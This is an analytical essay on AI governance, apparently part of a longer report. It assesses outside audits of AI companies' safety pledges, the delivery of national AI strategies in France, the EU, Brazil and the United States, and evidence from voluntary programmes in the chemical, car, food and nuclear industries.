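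None of these checkers can replace the others. An embedded evaluator is best placed to see what staff do day to day, a government institute can test for dangers that involve state secrets, and an auditor can apply one standard to several companies. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could use all three at once.

### What checking can fix without a law

Outside checks work best when a company breaks its pledge by mistake. A company that wants to keep its promise but has forgotten to switch on a monitor benefits from finding out, so it has good reason to welcome the auditor and act on the report. OpenAI's failure to use its tool seems to have been such a mistake, and no penalty would have been needed to correct it.

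Checks can also reduce suspicion between rivals, because a credible audit is better evidence than a press release that a company is being careful. The auditor need not publish everything. It could confirm to the other signatories that a company had carried out the agreed tests.

Deliberate breaches are harder to prevent with outside checks. A published finding lets customers and employees react, but a company that stands to gain billions by releasing first may accept a few weeks of bad headlines. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told reporters that "the only way" to reduce AI's risks is through liability, regulation and a change in the race itself. That understates how much checks can help with honest mistakes, but it seems right for a company that knowingly breaks its pledge and expects to profit.

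An auditor also cannot do much about a low standard. It can certify that a company meets its own rules, but the certificate may mislead people who assume the rules are strict. Publishing the standard with the result would help, because experts could then criticise the standard, but the company would still decide whether to raise it.

The largest gap in voluntary checks is that they miss companies that never agree to one. An auditor at Meta learns nothing about Microsoft or a Chinese developer. Signatories can also refuse to renew a contract, narrow its scope or cancel an evaluator's access, and they are most likely to want to when the findings are bad. A law requiring companies to admit an auditor would remove that choice, though a legislature would still have to decide who picks the auditor and what happens after a bad report.

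## What national AI strategies change

Governments also make unenforceable promises about AI. But many, unlike AI companies, are subject to a national audit office that can examine a ministry's accounts and publish what it finds. Audits and evaluations of AI policy in France, the European Union, Brazil and the United States show that governments delivered part of what they announced, most visibly in research. They also show that ministries spent less than planned, lost track of the money and failed to meet existing legal duties.

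### Counting strategies

"More than 60 governments" is a rough figure because the best-known databases don't count governments with a strategy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the main one. In March 2025, OECD.AI's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021) listed over 1,000 policy initiatives from 69 countries, territories and the EU. By April 2026, *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) covered more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. An initiative can be a single grant programme, so a country can have dozens without having a strategy.

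In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers give a narrower count of 56 countries with a current flagship strategy, based on x.Machina, a database they co-founded.

Counts of national AI strategies differ partly because researchers treat unfinished documents differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Mexico's strategy as still under development, while Antoine and Chalmers include Mexico among their 56. The United States is also hard to classify. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, noted that it had no national AI strategy as such, only a collection of laws, orders and plans that served the same purpose. Antoine and Chalmers treat the AI Action Plan of July 2025 as the American strategy.

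Regional plans and updates further confuse the count. Scotland has its own strategy, so a count of documents would include Britain at least twice, and a government that has rewritten its strategy twice would be counted three times. The OECD's database also has gaps. The consultancy Oxera had to add missing policies by hand for its *AI Policy Map* (2026).

The count is more certain within the EU. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* reports that 24 of the 27 member states had adopted a strategy by December 2024 and the other three were preparing one. Most of the recent growth is elsewhere. Stanford HAI reports that emerging economies produced more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024.

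### What governments write

Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategy of each country on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then combined the scores into two measures. "Governance orientation" weighs ethics and regulation against growth and innovation. "Functional emphasis" captures how much a text stresses what AI should deliver, including growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure. The countries fell into four clusters:

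| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation), the largest | Canada, France, Germany, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | United States, Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Britain, Ethiopia, Italy, Sweden |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | China, Argentina, Estonia, India, Japan, Peru, Singapore |
| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

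The largest group gives ethics and regulation substantial weight, so governments write about more than growth. But the scores measure emphasis in a text, not what a government does. The two measures also overlap, because growth and innovation count in both. A country's position depends on which document the researchers choose. Antoine and Chalmers say the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere on their map.

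None of the eight themes covers severe risks from frontier AI, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, and no published study seems to have counted how many strategies address them. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, rated strategies as high, medium or low on six attributes, including data management and capacity development, but these ratings do not show how many strategies address severe risks. A researcher could find out by checking the 56 documents for a few named dangers, and it would be more useful to also record whether each government made anyone responsible for dealing with them.

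For frontier AI, the strategies of the few countries with a leading developer matter most. The twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments come from six countries, which are spread across all four clusters. Fourteen of the companies are American or Chinese, and neither the United States nor China is in the cluster that stresses ethics and regulation.

### How a strategy can change behaviour

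A goal changes little until a government attaches some means of reaching it. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, compared goals with policy instruments in 15 to 20 strategies and found that some matched while others did not. Four instruments matter most here:

- **Budget.** Public money can pay for research, computing power or training that nobody else would fund.
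- **Procurement.** A government can refuse to buy AI from suppliers that do not meet its conditions. The British strategy of 2021, for instance, aimed to make the public sector an exemplar for AI procurement and ethics, according to the Civil Service College's *Strategising AI at the National Level*. But if a company earns 2 percent of its revenue from a government, a procurement rule puts only that 2 percent at risk.
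- **New agencies or posts.** These give somebody a reason to keep working on the strategy after the launch.
- **A commitment to legislate.** This can start work on a law that binds companies.

The United States, France and Brazil have used these instruments very differently. The information on France comes from *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the national audit office, the Cour des comptes. The information on Brazil comes from Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), an evaluation by a Brazilian Senate committee. Most of the information on the United States comes from Lawrence and colleagues and from a follow-up, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues' *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025).

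| | United States | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 65% of agencies requested no specific AI money for 2025; the Defense Department proposed $435 million for its AI office | About €1.3 billion in 2018–2022 and €1.1 billion planned for 2023–2025 | About R$23 billion planned for 2024–2028, including private money |
| Procurement | Guidance due in October 2021 was still missing in late 2022; a new order followed in July 2025 | Little used; the auditors want more | No clear controls yet on the risks of technology contracts |
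| New agencies or posts | A chief AI officer in each agency | A national coordinator, among more than 20 bodies involved | Ten applied research centres |
| Legislation | Orders in 2025 to remove barriers to AI and curb state AI laws | Mainly the EU's AI Act | A bill that passed the Senate in December 2024 and was still in the lower house a year later |

The United States and Brazil are in the same cluster, yet Brazilian senators voted for a bill to regulate AI according to its risks while the American president was trying to limit such laws. A strategy's emphasis is therefore a poor guide to whether a government will regulate.

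### Where the French money went

The Cour des comptes found that France had relied almost entirely on its budget, although the state could also have used regulation, taxes and partnerships with companies. The auditors compared what the government planned to spend in the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, with what it eventually committed:

| Area | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
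| Research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Business | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, apart from doctorates | 128 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,527** | **1,272** |

Research got about a third more than planned, business got less than a third of its planned money, and higher education below the doctorate got nothing. The money may have gone to research because universities and research institutes already knew how to run grants. These figures are approximate because officials had great difficulty reconstructing them for the auditors. Even when a government has published a budget, it is hard to hold anyone to a strategy whose spending can't be traced through the accounts.

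The second phase mainly aimed to spread AI through the economy. The government planned €1.1 billion for 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had first announced. By the end of June 2025, five-sixths of the way through the period, it had used only 35 percent of that, or roughly €385 million, which is less than a quarter of the original announcement. Part of the delay was justified, because the government had drawn up its plans before ChatGPT appeared and moved money to generative AI when the technology took off. But the auditors also blame the slow start of most programmes, and they found that business use of AI had not surged as expected.

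France also had successes. The number of its AI start-ups has doubled since 2021 to more than 1,000, and they raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. France rose from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. The Cour des comptes partly credits the strategy, which is plausible for the research centres and public computing facilities the strategy funded. How much the strategy helped start-ups is much harder to judge, because investors were putting money into AI companies in many countries after ChatGPT was released.

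France's AI strategy grew out of a 2018 report by the mathematician Cédric Villani. The government has yet to do serious work on about a third of the report's recommendations, and training was among the areas it neglected.

### Targets that nobody can check

The European Union has set larger targets but has less control over whether they are met. A news release from the European Court of Auditors (2024) gives the goal for public and private investment as €20 billion over 2018 to 2020, and then €20 billion in each year of the following decade. The OECD describes the later goal as raising annual investment to at least €20 billion by 2030. The first version requires €200 billion over the decade, while the second could be met with far less if annual investment reached €20 billion only in the final year.

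The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) concluded that the investment targets were too vague, that the European Commission had not updated them, and that its coordination with member states had limited effects. EU Reporter attributes the weak coordination to a lack of governance tools and adds that monitoring of investment was not systematic. The Commission cannot require national parliaments to fund the EU-wide targets it sets.

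Public computing is an exception. The number of state-backed AI computing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025. Stanford HAI attributes the increase largely to joint programmes such as EuroHPC, through which European countries buy supercomputers together. Unlike a common investment target, a shared machine gives each government something specific to pay for and use.

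Only 12 of the 27 EU member states have a dedicated budget for their AI strategy, according to the OECD. The others pay through individual ministries or wider digital programmes, which makes their spending harder to track but does not necessarily mean they spend less. More than half say they have evaluated their strategies, but relatively few have published the results. Unpublished evaluations can still help officials improve a programme, though voters and legislators cannot use them to find out what went wrong.

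The European Commission (2026) now uses the OECD's review as a baseline for updating national plans and intends to track investment through a new AI Observatory. The tracking would address part of the auditors' criticism if the Observatory publishes comparable figures every year.

The gap between planning and delivery also exists outside Europe and in areas other than AI. Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* reports on an OECD study of digital government in 36 of its members and eight candidate countries. The study found that these countries tend to be better at setting a direction than at implementation and monitoring.

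### Brazil's plan without measurable targets

Brazil adopted its AI strategy in 2021 and later added an investment plan for 2024 to 2028. The Senate committee judged the two together against nine criteria, including objectives, monitoring, budgeting and accountability. It found that Brazil only partly met eight and fell short on the ninth, risk management and internal control.

The R$23 billion in Brazil's plan combines public spending, public and private credit, and company contributions, so the government does not control all of it. The Senado Federal found no published table showing which budget lines belonged to the plan, or how much the government had authorised and spent on each. It also found no quantified targets with dates and no set of indicators with a schedule for measuring them, so spending the full amount would not show whether the plan worked.

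The committee found that officials recognised ethical and operational dangers but had no systematic method for managing them. It found no stress tests and no contingency plans for critical failures. For a government that intends to use AI in health care, these gaps are a more immediate problem than the lack of a policy on frontier models.

Brazil's ten research centres are the most tangible result. Since 2020 they have connected universities, companies and public bodies working on subjects such as health, farming and cybersecurity, and have trained specialists. The committee wants to give them stable multi-year funding tied to performance. It also suggests that Brazil copy a 2009 American programme that tied federal health money to proven results such as electronic prescribing. That would give hospitals and local governments a direct financial reason to change, which the present plan mostly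 lacks.

### Legal duties that agencies did not carry out

The American experience suggests that AI strategies can fail even when they are legally binding. Lawrence and colleagues studied three measures that had the force of law: the presidential orders on AI leadership (2019) and trustworthy AI in government (2020), and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They divided these into 45 duties and searched public records in October and November 2022 for evidence that the government had carried each one out. Where the wording was ambiguous, they gave the agencies the benefit of the doubt.

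| | Confirmed done | Not done by the deadline | Could not confirm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leadership order | 9 | 1 | 13 | 23 |
| Trustworthy AI order | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | **12** | **7** | **26** | **45** |

These counts follow from the percentages in the paper, whose summary table appears to have two column headings swapped. Lawrence and colleagues write that 11 duties were done, but only 12 matches the 27 percent they report.

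The result is uncertain because the middle group is so large. Some duties did not require agencies to publish anything, so the number completed could be anywhere from 12 to 38. The seven clear failures are harder to excuse. They include all four duties with deadlines in the AI in Government Act, the only one of the three texts that Congress had passed. For example, agencies had not produced guidance on buying and using AI or an estimate of how many AI specialists the government needed.

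The leadership order also required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. Of the 41 agencies that probably had to do so, five had published one by November 2022, 18 months after the deadline. An agency could comply without producing a useful plan. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section, whereas the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 laws that let it regulate AI and four rules or other actions it was planning.

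Agencies also had to publish lists of how they used AI. By the measure most favourable to them, 47 percent had not done so. Lawrence and colleagues blame shortages of staff, expertise and committed leadership, along with vague instructions. The White House had not made clear which agencies had to publish a plan, and the researchers got no answer when they asked. Hiring was difficult too. In 2020, about 60 percent of new PhDs in machine learning went into industry and less than 2 percent into government.

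Delivery improved greatly under a new order in 2023 and the detailed instructions that followed in 2024. Agencies had to publish plans for governing their own use of AI by late September 2024. According to Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 30 of 35 large agencies had by October 20 published either a plan or a statement that they did not use AI. That is 86 percent within about three weeks of the deadline, compared with 12 percent after 18 months. The two groups of agencies differ, and large agencies find paperwork easier, but the gap is too big for that to explain all of it. The White House had paid more attention this time, and the new instructions were clearer about who had to do what.

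Having more plans did not always give agencies much more capacity. Eighty-nine percent of the chief AI officers whom agencies had publicly named already had another major job. Of 42 agencies with plans, 25 said they were developing guidance on generative AI, but only nine explained how they would put safeguards into practice.

A new president can also change agencies' instructions. In January 2025, the Trump administration issued an order rescinding earlier AI directives. A strategy that rests on executive orders can therefore lose its legal basis while agencies are still learning to carry it out.

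### National leadership as a goal

Some critics think national strategies do more harm than good, because governments use them to urge their countries on in a race. Plenty of official language is competitive. The Stimson Center quotes China's 2017 strategy, which called for some Chinese AI technologies to reach a "world-leading level" by 2025. The American order of December 2025 against state AI laws aimed to enhance the country's "global AI dominance". Mihails Kozlovs, a member of the European Court of Auditors, warned in Eunews of a risk "that the winner takes all" and said the EU needed to pick up the pace.

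A national AI strategy that treats a Chinese or American victory as a national disaster could make companies less careful. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the more a team minds losing to a particular rival, the fewer precautions it takes. Such a strategy may encourage that attitude, especially if the government rewards companies that share it.

Public money probably adds little to the race between American companies. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, which is about 7 percent of the $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. The federal figure leaves out other help, such as tax breaks, but the gap is so large that these companies would almost certainly be racing without the grants.

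A government can speed up the race further by removing rules or declining to write them. The GIGA, a German research institute, warns that countries with permissive rules are likely to attract more business, but with a higher risk of misuse. If one country relaxes its rules to attract developers, others have a reason to follow, much as a company in the two-company game has a reason to race when its rival does.

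Brazil shows that a growth strategy can be used to argue against regulation even in a country far from the AI frontier. When the federal audit court (TCU) began monitoring the national strategy, it examined the risks that proposed AI laws posed to the strategy (*Primeira etapa do acompanhamento da Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*). In *Riscos da Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, it warned that a law could create barriers to development. The Senate committee, however, looked at the same strategy and called the AI bill the most important part of the country's regulatory agenda. Both sides can cite the strategy because its goals include ethical principles as well as the removal of barriers to innovation.

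This is good evidence that competition motivates governments, but it does not show how much faster AI has advanced because of their strategies. Researchers may never be able to measure that convincingly, because there are so few countries at the frontier to compare.

### Countries without a frontier company

Most governments, however, wrote their strategies to develop their economies and never meant to restrain frontier companies. Of the 56 countries that Antoine and Chalmers studied, 50 have no company among the Seoul signatories. Jamaica and Malawi can train teachers, improve public data and decide how their own hospitals use AI. It would be unreasonable to call their strategies failures because OpenAI's incentives stayed the same.

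Many governments also want more control over technology they now buy from abroad. Chatham House reports that middle powers worry about the legal risks of relying on foreign cloud and AI providers, especially American ones, and that this worry shapes what they build and buy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), which tracks "sovereign AI" projects, finds that countries treat them as first steps to meet particular needs, not as comprehensive programmes. India has the most projects, with 11. A government that builds a computing cluster to make its universities less dependent on an American company is competing in a sense, but it is not trying to reach superintelligence first.

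These countries still have some influence on frontier AI development, because leading developers want their land, electricity and customers. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project has partnerships in the United Arab Emirates, Britain, Argentina, South Korea, India and Norway. If a new data centre gives OpenAI more computing power for training, the host government is helping to speed up the AI race, whatever the aim of its strategy.

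A host government could ask for something in return, such as outside audits or prompt reports of serious incidents. On its own it would have little leverage, since OpenAI could build in another country that asked for less. If several hosts agreed on the same conditions, those conditions would be harder to avoid, particularly if electricity and suitable sites were scarce.

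## What other industries show

Researchers struggle to measure the effects of voluntary AI commitments because frontier AI has few developers, most of them signed the same texts, and the first major pledge dates only from 2023. Older industries are easier to study. When some chemical companies joined a safety programme and others did not, economists could compare the two groups over many years, using emissions figures that the law required from both. In other cases, a government tried both a voluntary target and a binding rule on much the same problem. None of these industries closely resembles AI, so their percentages should not be applied to it. They are more useful as evidence of how companies behave after making a promise.

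### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990 only 14 percent of the public had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30 percent in 1980. Its American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme it required all members to adopt from late 1989. The best-known test of whether the programme worked was published in 2000.

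*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, describes a programme that has a lot in common with AI safety frameworks. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. One code required companies to keep reducing waste without saying by how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the industry association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for doing too little.

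King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987, so the researchers had figures from before and after the programme began. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, up to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, counting a pound of arsenic as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that. This made the comparison fairer because members were unusually large, making up about a tenth of the firms but owning about a third of the plants.

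Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began, and in the main comparison they then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant under a stricter method that compares each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, but few firms changed their membership, so this test had little data. King and Lenox therefore avoid claiming that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, though they are more confident that it did not speed it up.

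After 1990, members of Responsible Care improved no faster than they had before, while other firms sped up. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and a trade association could have credited its own programme. Someone who looked only at the members could easily have drawn the same conclusion. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. They also raise the possibility that members reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

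The codes covered accidents as well as emissions, and the evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate shrank to 0.66 accidents, which is only 15 percent of the roughly 4.3 that the first estimate implies would have happened without membership. Even the smaller effect would save $180 million a year.

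The larger estimate depends on an assumption that is hard to check. Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, and careful ones may join more often, which would make the programme look better than it is. To correct for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used regulators' pressure on firms over pollution, which made firms more likely to join. They assume that this pressure affected accidents only by leading firms to join. But a company under pressure might also tighten its safety procedures in general, and the estimate would then include that improvement as an effect of Responsible Care.

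Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list another paper by the same two researchers among those that found voluntary programmes counterproductive for pollution. Responsible Care may therefore have made plants safer without making them cleaner. That would fit the incentive argument, since an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its staff, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

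### Adding outside certification

Responsible Care had an obvious weakness: nobody outside a company checked its report. The programme required third-party certification from 2005, which gave economists a second experiment. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

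Neither result rules out a small effect, because accidents are rare and a small improvement could be hard to distinguish from chance. The accident result is also consistent with the earlier one, because if membership had already prevented many accidents by 2001, there were fewer left for certification to prevent. Still, supporters of outside checks would have expected a larger effect.

The most likely explanation is that the auditors were checking the wrong thing. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*, the industry's own summary, describes the audits as confirming that companies have implemented the programme's requirements. If the requirement is to have a plan for reducing waste, an honest auditor has to pass a company with a weak plan.

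King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The two certification studies make that claim hard to accept, at least for emissions and accidents.

### The dispute over 33/50

Governments also run voluntary programmes, and the American 33/50 programme is one of the most studied. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched it in 1991 and asked companies to cut their releases of 17 dangerous chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Releases fell by much more than the target, according to *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, a Resources for the Future article by the economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer.

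However, the EPA measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began. A company whose releases had fallen 20% by 1991 was more than halfway to the first target before it had promised anything. Legal requirements also caused some of the cuts. The Montreal Protocol was phasing out two of the chemicals because they damage the ozone layer, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Some companies joined mainly to get recognition for work they had already begun.

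Several studies nevertheless linked participation to faster cuts. One that left out the two ozone-damaging chemicals found the reverse, with participation leading to higher emissions. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, argued that earlier researchers had used data that were too coarse. A company could join while only some of its plants took part, so a study of whole companies counts plants that did nothing as participants. Looking at individual plants, Bi and Khanna found that releases fell significantly faster at those taking part, though they also report some attenuation of the effect. Vidovic and colleagues, on the other hand, cite work by Vidovic and Khanna that found voluntary programmes ineffective. (These are different Khannas: Madhu worked with Bi, and Neha with Vidovic.)

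The programme may well have helped, but if its estimated effect changes sign when researchers drop two of the 17 chemicals, it is poor evidence that voluntary programmes can produce large cuts. Economists were still arguing about its effect two decades after it began, even though it had better data than any AI pledge.

### How much voluntary programmes usually achieve

Morgenstern and Pizer compared 33/50 with six programmes on energy and climate change in the United States, Europe and Japan to find out how far each had reduced emissions or energy use below what they would have been without it.

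| Programme | Reward or pressure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 33/50, toxic releases (US) | Publicity and some fear of regulation | Up to 28%, but disputed |
| Danish energy agreements | Near-total rebate of a green tax for heavy energy users, repayable on failure | 2 to 8% |
| British climate change agreements | Part of a package that included an energy tax | Modest |
| Japanese industry's climate plan | Threat of a tax or emissions trading | On course for its target, but a weak economy makes the effect unclear |
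| Californian energy programmes for households | Expert advice | Several percent in at least two of three programmes |
| German cement industry's climate pledge | None at first, government pressure later | No faster than in the previous two decades |
| Climate Wise, industrial energy use (US) | Technical advice and publications | Little or none, and nothing visible after two years |

The energy programmes all had effects below 10 percent, typically about 5 percent. In *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Morgenstern and Pizer put the overall figure at probably not more than 5 percent. They note that this is not trivial, since some countries' commitments under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, were about that size. But they could not fully rule out that participants would have made the cuts anyway.

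The German pledge again shows that meeting targets proves little about whether a pledge changed anything. By 2000 German industry had met most of its targets, five years early. But cement makers, the only industry with enough data to check, improved their fuel efficiency at about the same rate under the pledge as in the 20 years before it.

Among the energy programmes, those with the strongest incentives, whether money or threats, had the largest effects, but only by a few percentage points. The incentives were better at getting companies to join. Participation can matter because a 5 percent cut by companies responsible for 90 percent of emissions removes 4.5 percent of the total, while the same cut by companies responsible for a fifth of emissions removes 1 percent. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme with an unusual incentive to join. Firms that earned a certificate for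 being clean could effectively delay inspections and possible fines.

A government might offer faster data-centre permits to AI developers that accept outside evaluators. On this evidence, such an offer would probably bring in more companies but would be less likely to persuade any of them to slow down.

### Carmakers' promise and the law that replaced it

The European carmakers' promise is a simpler test, because a law later replaced it. In March 1998 their association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. That was a quarter below the 1995 level of 186 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a reference page on the agreements. The European Union's later regulation records that the Japanese and Korean associations promised the same for 2009. IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) reported that the carmakers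 wanted to avoid legislation.

The promise was much firmer than most AI pledges because it set a numerical target and a deadline, and the European Commission reported on progress every year. By 2003 the average new car emitted about 164 grams, almost 12 percent less than in 1995. The industry had been cutting emissions by a little under 3 grams a year and now needed to cut nearly 5 grams a year to meet the deadline.

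By 2006 it was quite clear that the European carmakers would miss the target, according to *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) by the campaign group Transport & Environment. The group also says that recognition of this failure inspired the binding targets. The regulation followed in 2009, and the European Commission (2009) then stopped monitoring progress towards the promise because the law had superseded it.

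One reason for the failure may be that the members of each association had to meet the target collectively. If ten equally large carmakers share an average, a company that cuts its own emissions by 10 grams pays for the whole improvement but lowers the average by only 1 gram. If the industry fails, the public blames every company. The law instead made each manufacturer responsible for its own cars. According to the International Energy Agency's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, the limit of 130 grams applied to 65 percent of a manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015.

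The law's target was less ambitious than the carmakers' promise. They had talked of reaching 120 grams by 2012, but the law required only 130 grams by 2015. A company risks little by setting an ambitious target that nobody will enforce. AI developers' support for a law that requires less than their own policies does not necessarily mean the law is pointless.

The case has no comparison group, so it is better evidence that the promise failed than of how much the law achieved. Transport & Environment notes that in 2008 carmakers were introducing fuel-saving technology partly because of the coming regulation, but also because of record oil prices and new emissions-based car taxes. The threat of a law had existed since 1998, but carmakers seem to have taken it more seriously once legislators were writing one.

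### Sugar in British food and drinks

Britain ran a voluntary target and a tax side by side. In 2016 the government asked the food industry to cut sugar by 20 percent by 2020 in the foods that contribute most to children's sugar intake. It also announced a levy on sugary soft drinks, which manufacturers could avoid by cutting a drink's sugar below 5 grams per 100 millilitres. The UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022) reports the final results.

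| Products | Rule | Period | Change in average sugar content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft drinks covered by the levy | Tax | 2015–2020 | -46% |
| Pre-packed milk-based drinks | Voluntary 20% target, with a threat to extend the levy | 2017–2020 | -29.7% |
| Foods sold in shops | Voluntary 20% target | 2015–2020 | -3.5% |
| Foods eaten out or taken away | Voluntary 20% target | 2017–2020 | -0.2% |

The tax does not explain all of the gap between 46 and 3.5 percent. Sugar is easier to replace in drinks, where companies can use a sweetener, than in biscuits or chocolate bars, where it makes up much of the bulk. The measures also differ. The shop figures are weighted by sales, so they change when customers switch products, even if no recipe does. For example, sugar in sweet spreads fell by 10.1 percent largely because people bought more peanut butter. The eating-out figures are not weighted by sales,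 and the figures for milk-based drinks include only added sugar.

Technical difficulty is not the whole explanation either, since some manufacturers could do far more than the average. Breakfast cereals fell by 14.9 percent and yogurts by 13.5 percent, though none of the ten food categories reached 20 percent.

Milk-based drinks are the most interesting case, because they are closer to soft drinks and were initially exempt from the levy. Sustain, a campaign group, points out that the government had warned their manufacturers that it would extend the levy to them if they missed the target. Pre-packed milk drinks comfortably beat the target. Sugar in yogurt drinks, which had the same target, fell by only 7.1 percent, and sugar in milkshakes sold in open cups by cafés and restaurants rose by 12.7 percent. These results fit the idea that a credible threat can achieve much of what a law would,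 but they cover too few groups of products to prove it.

The government eventually extended the levy to milk-based drinks anyway, and gave companies until January 2028 to change their recipes or pay it, according to the Association for the Study of Obesity's *Government announces extension of Soft Drinks Industry Levy*. Makers of yogurt drinks had little reason to complain. But a company that had beaten its target might reasonably conclude that its voluntary effort had only delayed the levy by a few years, and make less effort next time.

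The levy also had limits. Sales of the drinks it covered rose by 21.3 percent, so the total sugar in them fell by only about a third, although their average sugar content fell by nearly half. The UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* puts the fall in average sugar between 2015 and 2024 at 47 percent, almost the same as the figure for 2020. Most manufacturers of sweeter drinks had got below 5 grams by 2019, after which further cuts saved them no tax. Companies tend to meet the threshold in a binding rule and then stop.

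### Nuclear operators and their regulator

The best-known success of industry self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear operators assess one another's plants. King and Lenox cite a detailed 1994 case study in which Joseph Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Because it covers only one industry, the study is weaker evidence than the comparisons of chemical plants, but it helps to explain what Responsible Care lacked.

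INPO could not close a plant itself, but its critical reports carried weight because it could show its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO chose to do this only twice, with the commission ordering a shutdown in one case, but every operator knew that INPO could do it again.

Peer pressure alone seems to have been much weaker. The chemical association also relied on shame. It held thousands of meetings a year where leading companies could identify laggards and press them to improve, but its members cleaned up no faster than other firms.

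King and Lenox mention two other differences. INPO had fewer members, and government regulation had reduced competition between them. An operator that shuts a reactor for repairs loses money, but if rivals cannot easily take its customers, it does not risk losing its place in the market. It can also tell other operators about a near miss without helping a competitor. An AI developer does risk losing its place in the market if it pauses to fix a safety problem, and it helps its competitors if it tells them about a near miss.

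INPO and the commission were working on the same plants at the same time, so nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed to the improvement. INPO's example therefore supports voluntary rules backed by law much better than it supports self-regulation in place of a regulator.

### Binding treaties without enforcement

Even legally binding rules can change little. Steven Hoffman, a lawyer at York University in Canada, led a ten-year review, published in 2022, of research on whether international treaties work. As he explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, his team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Of the six policy areas they examined, only trade and finance had treaties that measurably achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian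 crises, the sea and security generally did not.

Hoffman and colleagues also compared four treaty features: enforcement mechanisms and procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, were associated with better results. This gives reason to doubt that disclosure alone will restrain AI companies, though a company whose customers can leave is under more pressure than a government that reports on itself to a UN committee.

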